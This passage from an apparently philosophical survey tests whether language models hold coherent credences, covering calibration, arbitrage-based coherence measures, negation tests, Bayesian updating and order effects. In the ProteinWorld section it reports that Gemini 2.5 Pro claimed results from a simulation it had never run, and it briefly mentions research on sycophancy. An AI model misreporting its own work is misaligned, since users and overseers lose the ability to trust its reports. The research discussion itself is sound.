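Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with partial proofs, that training finds whatever adjustments are easy to learn. Such an adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

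The theory held up well in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, even the smallest. On mathematics, the same models became badly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first, as one would expect if they cannot predict an answer before working it out. With written reasoning, the most common answer to simple word problems was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples, so the models were underconfident. In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

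If this explanation is correct, a base model has an internal state that carries the probability of each answer before the model chooses any wording. This is closer to a credence than the probability of a string is. But the state concerns what the model is about to write, and the theory implies only that it will match the answers found in text like the training text. If most writers repeat a mistake, a perfectly trained model would assign it a high probability.

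Few people use base models, because developers train them further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems. The effect on calibration depends on the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained to predict example conversations were better calibrated than one trained further on preferences between answers. Unlike the loss for predicting text, preference training does not penalise a model for inaccurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers has a similar defect, since it does not reward a model for being unsure when it should be. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy but raised its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. The damage is avoidable. In experiments on small models in *On the effectiveness of reward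 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined up to 20 open models and 685,000 responses to mostly scientific questions. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all their probability on a single answer label, whatever the question. Some models trained to reason at length, such as gpt-oss, did the same, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probability spread over several answers. This collapse is worse for Field's purposes than ordinary overconfidence, because if credences of 0.6 and 0.9 both turn into numbers near 1, the readout can no longer show that two sentences differ in role.

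Müller and colleagues also found that agreement among sampled answers stayed well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even after long chains of reasoning, where Nakkiran and colleagues often found poor calibration. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. One of their main measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if confidence is always too low. Sampled answers seem to carry information about how likely a model is to be right, but it is less clear that their frequencies can be read as probabilities after instruction tuning or reasoning training.

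### Stated confidence in recent models

When Müller and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models how sure they were, the models kept repeating a few high numbers that had no correlation with accuracy. Larger commercial models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of these could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stated probabilities were graded by their average Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite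 at 0.367.

These Brier scores depend on knowing the answer as well as on calibration, so the guesser gets 0.1875 despite being perfectly calibrated. Comparing confidence with accuracy directly shows calibration more clearly. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in the benchmark. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a question-answering test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

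Predicting one's own success at research is harder still. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing problems that were already solved or badly formulated left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Forecasting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25 instead of 0.351. The forecasts were still informative, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved about 5% of the 42 problems with forecasts in the fifties and three of the eight with forecasts in the eighties.

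The design probably makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on an unselected list, because a model that searches a whole field for problems it gives itself a high chance of solving will tend to pick ones where that chance is overestimated. Even so, a forecast six times too high can't be a good guide to what the model will achieve. It could still be a distorted measure of a credence, since the forecasts were in roughly the right order.

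### Arbitrage profit

To measure coherence one needs no facts at all, only a set of stated probabilities and the logical relations among the events. Andrews and Sarkar play the part of a bettor who knows nothing about the world and tries to profit from the model's numbers. Take n events and list all the outcomes that they distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. The model gives event i the probability pᵢ, and the bettor stakes bᵢ on it, with a negative stake for a bet against it. A stake of bᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and returns bᵢ if the event happens, so in outcome j the bettor gains

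Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The arbitrage profit is the largest number t for which there are stakes with

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on the total stake stops the bettor from multiplying any sure gain indefinitely. Splitting each stake into an amount for the event and an amount against it makes finding t a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard software can solve it exactly. By the Dutch book theorem, t is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

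Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.6. The bettor sells two slips at these probabilities, one paying 0.5 if A happens and the other paying 0.5 if it doesn't. The slips bring in 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, and exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor keeps 0.15 whatever happens. A coherent pair must add up to 1, and the nearest is 0.55 and 0.45. Reaching it moves each probability by 0.15, and any other coherent pair would move one of them further, so the distance to the nearest coherent pair equals the sure profit.

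This is true in general if the distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference on any single event. Half of the proof is short. Let q be a coherent set in which every qᵢ is within d of pᵢ. If the outcomes had the probabilities behind q, the bettor's average gain would be Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d because the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed gain can't be larger than an average one, so the arbitrage profit is at most d.

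The other half follows from a game between the bettor, who chooses the stakes, and an opponent, who chooses a probability distribution q over the outcomes to minimize the bettor's average gain. The gain is linear in each player's choice, so by the minimax theorem it is the same whoever chooses first. If the bettor chooses first, the opponent's best reply is to make the worst outcome certain, and the gain is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where q and p differ most. The opponent therefore picks the q that makes this largest difference as small as possible, and the gain equals the distance from p to the nearest coherent set of probabilities.

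The result makes the measure useful for Field's theory. An arbitrage profit of 0.002 means that a single probability function comes within 0.002 of every probability the model gave. The measure covers only the events the model was asked about, and adding events can raise the profit but never lower it.

### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of stock returns. They used 100 cases, each a stock on a given day. In each case, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next one. Four ranges cover every possible return z: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers.

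In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one is certain to gain about 0.011.

This was an unusually bad case for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average profit was 0.002067. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of that, since the model gave its answers to four decimal places. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Andrews and Sarkar ran the same test on 14 other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994. Making its answers coherent would typically require changing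 at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

The 15 models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores all lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157, while the profits differed by a factor of nearly a hundred. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, which limits how far apart the Brier scores can be, so the contrast might be smaller on questions where knowledge helps more.

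Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then added 16 questions about both together, such as whether both would fall in the lowest range. The joint questions raised the average profit by 0.00244. Adding questions cannot lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the linked sets, but not the dispersed ones, the four joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, which gives the numbers one more equation to satisfy. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021. These amounts are small, but Field's definition covers all of a thinker's sentences, which have far more connections than eight questions about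 stocks.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising the profit up to about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking, for example that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they felt optimistic. Most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Treating a note as evidence about the stock would not justify this, because all 14 questions about a case came with the same note, and such evidence should move the 14 credences together and leave them coherent. The incoherence is easier to excuse for one of the worst notes, which said that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. That note supports a positive return when the question is whether the return will be positive, but a negative return when the question is whether it will be negative, so a sensible forecaster who gave the user's opinion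 some weight would also give incoherent answers.

Chance variation in the answers explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt nearly removed the incoherence, reducing the profit to about the level that rounding would produce.

Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that the models may forecast more coherently if they are induced to reason across events. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction, taken from cognitive science, between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, which also depends on how the question is asked. The models do have this ability, but it may not be the one Field's theory needs. A model given all the questions together can choose probabilities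 for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten, but it would then have constructed a coherent function in order to answer. Field's theory needs a function that already exists when the questions are asked one at a time, and when they were asked that way, even the most coherent of the 15 models was slightly incoherent.

### Statements and their negations

The simplest axiom to test is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Li, He and Li (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026) tested it on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and on the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. In 100 of them, the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it is correct, whether it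 is not correct, and whether one of the other two is correct.

They measured Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities in two ways. The first-token readout is close to Hofweber and colleagues' share of assent, but it counts only "yes" and "no". For the verbalized readout, they asked the model to write down its probabilities. For each of 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, they added the two probabilities, and the error in the table is the average distance of that sum from 1. In the last two columns, any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes.

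| Readout | Average error | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

The arbitrage profit on a single pair is half its error, so these averages correspond to profits of about 0.03, 0.15 and 0.06.

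Jev's answers vary slightly when a question is repeated, and this alone would produce some error. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and calculated that a coherent system with the same variation would have an average error of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's 0.064. Averaging the two answers to each question only lowered Jev's error to 0.063.

Confidence could also distort the comparison, because a model that always answers near 0 or 1 has little room for small discrepancies and might look coherent for that reason alone. Li and colleagues therefore compared errors on only the 253 pairs in which Jev and the first-token readout gave the statement nearly the same probability. Jev's error fell to 0.028 on these pairs and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.257, so the difference of 0.229 was as large as before. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" did not explain the difference either, since it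 grew when they were excluded.

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B come from the same weights and err in opposite directions. With the first-token readout, the model gives "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 on average and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. The word "not" doesn't fully explain the low total, since the model also gives too little probability to the same complement phrased as "either of the other two". When the model writes its probabilities down, the totals are too high. At least part of the incoherence must therefore come from the readout, as Li and colleagues conclude. This is a problem for defining credence as a share of assent, because that definition counts a quirk in how the model answers certain questions as an incoherent set of beliefs.

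Jev did worse with three alternatives than with two. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, compared with 0.71 for the first-token readout. When they asked it to choose among the labels, its probabilities always added up to 1, as the format requires, but differed from the separate answers by about 0.09 per label. A system could also pass all these tests without any information about which label is correct. If it gave 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each complement, it would be coherent and even calibrated, since one label in three is right. Li and colleagues checked that Jev was not doing this, and found that the label it rated highest was correct in 63.8% of the items.

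This evidence comes from one language model with its reasoning switched off, and others do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for statements and their negations added up to almost exactly 1. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a law that connects conditional with unconditional probabilities. Two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and three had persistent errors that varied from item to item.

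### The likeness to human errors

Psychologists have measured incoherence in people for decades, and some of their tests carry over directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used sums of judgments that must be zero for any coherent thinker, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

People's answers satisfy the upper equation fairly well on average. The lower equation adds two judgments and subtracts one, and people's total for it is above zero. The error is about twice as large in equations with two more additions than subtractions. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold in England on a random day in 2025, and found the same pattern. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was coherent. When a question was repeated,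 the models' answers also varied most near 0.5, as people's do.

A theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler accounts for both findings. It assumes that a thinker has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but can't read it off directly. The thinker draws N mental samples, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation that probabilities are moderate, whose strength is β. The average judgment is then

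(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every judgment towards 0.5. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". These are coherent, but the judgments become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50. The judgments for a statement and its negation still add up to 1, because the two pulls cancel. For example, 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.34 and 0.66.

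Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict text leads language models to do something similar. They admit that their data can't rule out a rival account, in which random noise corrupts the samples. The more recent results fit the theory only in part. Jev's average for a single label was 0.380, where coherence requires 0.333. If we choose the strength of the pull to match that average, the formula gives 0.620 for both "either of the other two" and "not this label". Jev's average was close to this for the first, at 0.624, but higher for the second, at 0.674. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities do not fit at all, since a pull towards 0.5 can't make the probabilities of three alternatives add up to 0.71. Sampling also doesn't look like a good explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeats its answer exactly.

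The human results show that exact coherence is too strict a condition for having conceptual roles. Field's theory was about human thinkers, and it would apply to no one if small violations of the axioms ruled a thinker out. The Bayesian Sampler also shows how a thinker with a coherent underlying probability function could state incoherent probabilities. For a network, that defence requires a distortion that connects the underlying function with the stated numbers and does not change arbitrarily between forms of question. Jev's answers about single labels and pairs of labels could come from one such distortion, but its answers to negated questions would need another.

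## Conditional credences and learning from evidence

Field's definition compares conditional credences, but most coherence tests so far have elicited only unconditional ones from models. An experimenter can get a language model's credence in A given C in three ways, which can produce three different numbers.

### Supposing, learning and dividing

Let A be "the parcel is at the bay" and C be "the camera is broken". The experimenter can ask the model to suppose that the camera is broken and then judge how likely the parcel is to be at the bay. A second way is to tell the model, as news, that the camera is broken, and then ask about the parcel. The third way is to ask for P(A and C) and P(C) separately and divide the first by the second.

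If the model is coherent and P(C) is above zero, supposing and dividing give the same number. Learning also gives that number if the model conditionalises and learns nothing except C. The model rarely learns only C, because it usually also learns something about the source of the evidence. If a technician reports the fault, the model also learns that a technician has visited the bay and might have moved the parcel. Supposing and learning differ most for propositions about what anyone knows. When it supposes that the camera is broken, the model may give a fairly high credence to nobody having noticed. Once somebody reports the fault, that credence should drop to 0.

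Field's definition uses credence under a supposition rather than a ratio of credences, so that it can cover conditions with zero probability. On Block's causal reading, a role consists of the effects that evidence actually has, which sounds more like learning than supposing. The choice between supposing and learning makes little difference for a thinker who conditionalises, because their credence in A after the report is P(A|C and the report), which the definition already covers.

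A language model has no separate input for suppositions, so the experimenter adds C to the prompt either way, and only a few surrounding words show whether it is a hypothesis or a fact. The word "suppose" can also invite the model to imagine someone bringing C about. Peter Potash's *Latent Coherence* includes problems where observing C and bringing it about give different probabilities. In one, a laboratory has records of 500 batteries, and its technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer and better production line. Given that a battery had a slow charge, the probability that it kept its capacity is 0.598. If someone gave a slow charge to a battery picked at random, the probability would be only 0.526. Field's definition uses the first number. The seven models that Potash tested almost always handled such interventions consistently. The only clear errors were on one problem,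 where DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 gave the ordinary conditional probability instead of the probability under the intervention.

### The law of total probability

Potash's main test checks conditional credences against unconditional ones without asking about conjunctions. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the possible states of some hidden variable. A coherent thinker's credences satisfy

P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X|z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X|z₂) + …

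In one problem, X is the claim that a textile plant will close, and several news sources disagree about it. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model must infer from their records and reports whether the Vigoum Gazette is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

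Potash put each of these questions to the models in a separate session. Other problems were about machine faults or about chains of claims involving invented people and companies. Some gave every probability as a number, while others used only words such as "usually". The measure of incoherence is the gap between the direct answer for X and the value calculated from the other answers, with both converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Near 0% or 100%, the same gap is fewer percentage points, so a move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%.

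A gap could arise merely because the model answers differently when the wording changes. To check this, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the gaps for one problem are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average to zero and look like noise. If they are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, rewording the question does not remove the incoherence. The size of the persistent part is

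√(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

where r̄ is a problem's average gap over the three wordings and σ² is the variance due to wording. The formula subtracts a third of that variance because this much of it remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.62 |
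| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.40 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large errors than the mean gap does, so it can be larger. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was exact on most problems and consistently wrong on a few.

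GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean gap, but they differ in how their gaps vary with the wording of the question, which matters for Field's theory. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, as they would if the model had coherent credences and the wording perturbed its answers. Gemini's gaps stay away from zero however the question is worded, and no constant correction would remove them, because their size and direction vary from problem to problem.

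The models were nearly coherent on short problems that stated every probability, where the mean gap never exceeded 0.055. The mean gap was much larger on chains of claims with verbal descriptions, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for answers with a gap above 0.5 as for answers with a gap of at most 0.1. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, and when Potash compared different wordings of one question, the wording that led a model to reason for longer did not make it more coherent.

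A model can satisfy the law even if its conditional credences are wrong. Suppose the two hidden states are equally likely, and the correct conditional credences for X are 0.6 given one and 0.4 given the other. A model that swapped them would still get the correct total of 0.5. The test also cannot distinguish supposing from learning, because its prompt combines them in the words "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". Potash's software includes a plainer "assume" wording, but the study did not use it.

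The problems also leave out rare conditions. Potash kept only problems in which the probabilities of X and of the hidden states lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because almost any answers look coherent when these probabilities are near 0 or 1. A photograph in front of the warehouse camera would be far too improbable to qualify, but such conditions may be the only ones that distinguish two goal concepts.

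Failing a test of this kind does not show that a model has no credences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a more general version of the law to the probabilities that models report, and separately checks whether those probabilities match the models' decisions. It points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a probability distribution.

### How far a sentence moves the odds

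A thinker who learns something should revise its credences by Bayes' theorem, which follows from the division rule. For two rival hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, it says

P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) = [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this on base models from five families in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). In one of their examples, the hypotheses are "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and "My favourite author is Jane Austen", and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers". They measured the factor by which the evidence changed the model's odds between the two names, and compared it with the likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the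 probability the model gave the evidence after each name. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the logarithms of these two quantities over 6,460 cases.

A language model's probabilities over strings are coherent, but that does not guarantee a perfect score. A text with the name first and a text with the evidence first are different strings, and the probability axioms do not require their probabilities to be related. The agreement must come from training. It improved with model size, from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters.

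A correlation does not measure the size of the updates, which were too small in every model. Imran and colleagues fitted a line to the observed and expected updates, and its slope was 0.482 for the largest Qwen model. A perfect Bayesian's slope would be 1. Suppose two authors are equally probable, and the evidence is four times as probable given the first author as given the second. The first author's probability should rise to 0.8, but with a slope of 0.482 it rises on average to about 0.66. Imran and colleagues do not know why the updates are too small, but they suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names.

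Uniformly weak updating, like uniform exaggeration, would not matter for Field's definition, because two sentences with the same role would still get the same updates. The scatter is more serious. A correlation of 0.743 leaves about 45% of the variation in the updates unexplained, and errors of that kind could give different updates to two sentences that should get the same one. It also remains unclear whether these are credences in the relevant propositions at all, since a preference for Jane Austen belongs to an imagined speaker.

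*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same coefficient on models playing games, and compared a model's stated beliefs with beliefs decoded from its internals. In the early rounds, the internal updates followed Bayes' theorem substantially more closely than the stated ones, which is further evidence that the readout causes some of the incoherence in stated credences. But the internal updates became less Bayesian as the games went on, which suggests that models have difficulty with a long history of evidence even internally.

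### Updating on a series of observations

The base models in the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient study could not reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that stronger models mostly obey the probability axioms within a single conversation, and then compared models with and without reasoning.

One of their two tasks is the game 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model keeps a list of candidate animals and judges how well each fits all the answers so far. It also judges how well each animal fits each answer separately. If it puts the probability of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" at 0.9 for a duck and 0.3 for a cat, then a "yes" should triple the odds of duck against cat. Multiplying these separate judgments gives the credences that Bayes' theorem requires. The task therefore measures whether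 the model's credences are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate about animals.

In the other task, ProteinWorld, the answer is fixed from outside. The model must classify a protein into one of eight invented classes, using up to six laboratory measurements. The prompt states the prior probability of each class and the exact distributions that connect classes with measurements. In both tasks, Filbry and colleagues compared the model's credences m with the Bayesian ones b by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

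KL(b‖m) = Σ b(h) × log(b(h)/m(h))

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is very large when a model rules out a hypothesis that is still likely.

Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged from Bayes' theorem after a few observations in both tasks. Their final probability for the right answer was also, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions. With reasoning, the divergence in ProteinWorld fell almost to zero, and Gemma-4-31B-it identified proteins as well as the Bayesian did. The improvement in 20 Questions was large but less complete, though Gemma-4-31B-it was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) similarly reports that extended reasoning greatly improves how models draw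 inferences from evidence, but only modestly improves how they choose what evidence to collect.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the problem needed a numerical simulation, then reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it was given a Python environment, it wrote and ran a simulation, and its credences came close to the Bayesian ones.

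ProteinWorld shows that a reasoning model can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers in its prompt, but this tells us little about whether the model's own credences are coherent. The 20 Questions result is more relevant to Field because the likelihoods came from the model. However, that result is weaker, and ten questions about animals are a small sample of a credence function. These gains do not conflict with Potash's finding about longer reasoning, because Filbry and colleagues compared some reasoning with none.

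It is also not obvious that Bayes' theorem should be used to correct a model's answers when the two disagree. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate, because exact calculation from inaccurate probabilities can give inaccurate answers. If so, the model's direct answer after C can contain information about A that is missing from its stated priors and likelihoods. The direct answer is still the better candidate for Field's conditional credence, because his definition treats conditional credences as basic. But anyone who uses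 it must accept that it is inconsistent with the model's other stated credences.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of the questions substantially changed the credences that models reported after receiving evidence, and GPT-4o tended to report a lower credence than its own earlier estimates implied. *BASIL* (2025) also compares models' updated credences with the values implied by their earlier estimates, to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It explicitly does not assume that reported probabilities correspond to internal states.

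### Expected future credences

A coherent thinker cannot expect new evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. In the textile plant example, the credence in closure is 0.307. If the thinker is about to learn whether the Gazette is careful, its credence will become 0.114 or 0.374, and the probability-weighted average of these is 0.307 again. If the average were higher, the thinker would already have a reason to raise its credence. A coherent thinker's credences therefore form a martingale, a random sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one.

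In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned this into a test of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. They showed a model 50 flips of a biased coin and let it generate more, adding each new flip to the prompt before the next. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so the model's average prediction should not drift. The models tested included Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Most passed when they generated 25 flips, but failures were more common with 100. In a similar test with numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

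The failures show that the models did not treat the flips as exchangeable, that is, as flips whose order carries no information. The flips were exchangeable, so the models were mistaken about how coins behave, but the failures do not show that a Dutch book is possible. A language model's string probabilities are coherent, so its prediction for the hundredth flip always equals the average of the predictions it would make after generating the flips in between. The martingale test also requires the prediction for the hundredth flip to equal the prediction for the fifty-first, and a coherent forecaster who thought the coin was slowly wearing down would fail this requirement.

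Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are sensitive to order and calculate what it costs them. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in the order g, and q̄ the model's average prediction over all orders. Then

average of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

where J is the price of relying on a single order instead of the average. J cannot be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

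Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.5, and the model assigns heads 0.6 for half of the orderings of the examples and 0.4 for the rest. The average prediction equals the Bayesian one, so the excess loss is all J, about 0.029 bits per prediction. Measured excess losses were of similar size. With 256 examples of a two-way outcome, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had losses 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than the Bayesian predictions.

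That is a small loss for a system whose job is to predict text, but the example shows how much sensitivity to order is compatible with a small loss. If a credence moves between 0.4 and 0.6 when the evidence is rearranged, then someone who compares two sentences on the same evidence in different orders could find a difference in role where there is none. Chlon and colleagues defend the claim that, on average, models learn much as Bayesians do. But Field's theory requires a credence that the model has on the particular occasion, or at least a reason to treat the average credence as the model's own.

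In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one session, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent underlying belief that it cannot express immediately.

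Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the distribution it settled into after repeated answering was right only 50% of the time. The distribution may instead settle because the model copies the pattern of its recent answers. When the experimenters began the session with five independent answers from the model, its answers drifted less and accuracy returned to 78%.

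Kim and colleagues also trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. This greatly reduced the drift without reducing accuracy, so the incoherence is not an inevitable result of how these networks work. Calibration improved in some tests and worsened in others. As they acknowledge, such training stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

### Training a model to update

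Training can also target the updates themselves. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user preferred. A Bayesian assistant would start with a probability for every possible set of preferences and revise these probabilities after each round.

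One version of the language model Gemma 2 9B was trained to reproduce the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and another to predict the user's actual choices. Training on the recommendations worked at least as well, even though the Bayesian assistant is sometimes wrong about the user. A likely reason is that the user's next choice may be impossible to predict after only one or two rounds, while the Bayesian recommendation always reflects the evidence so far.

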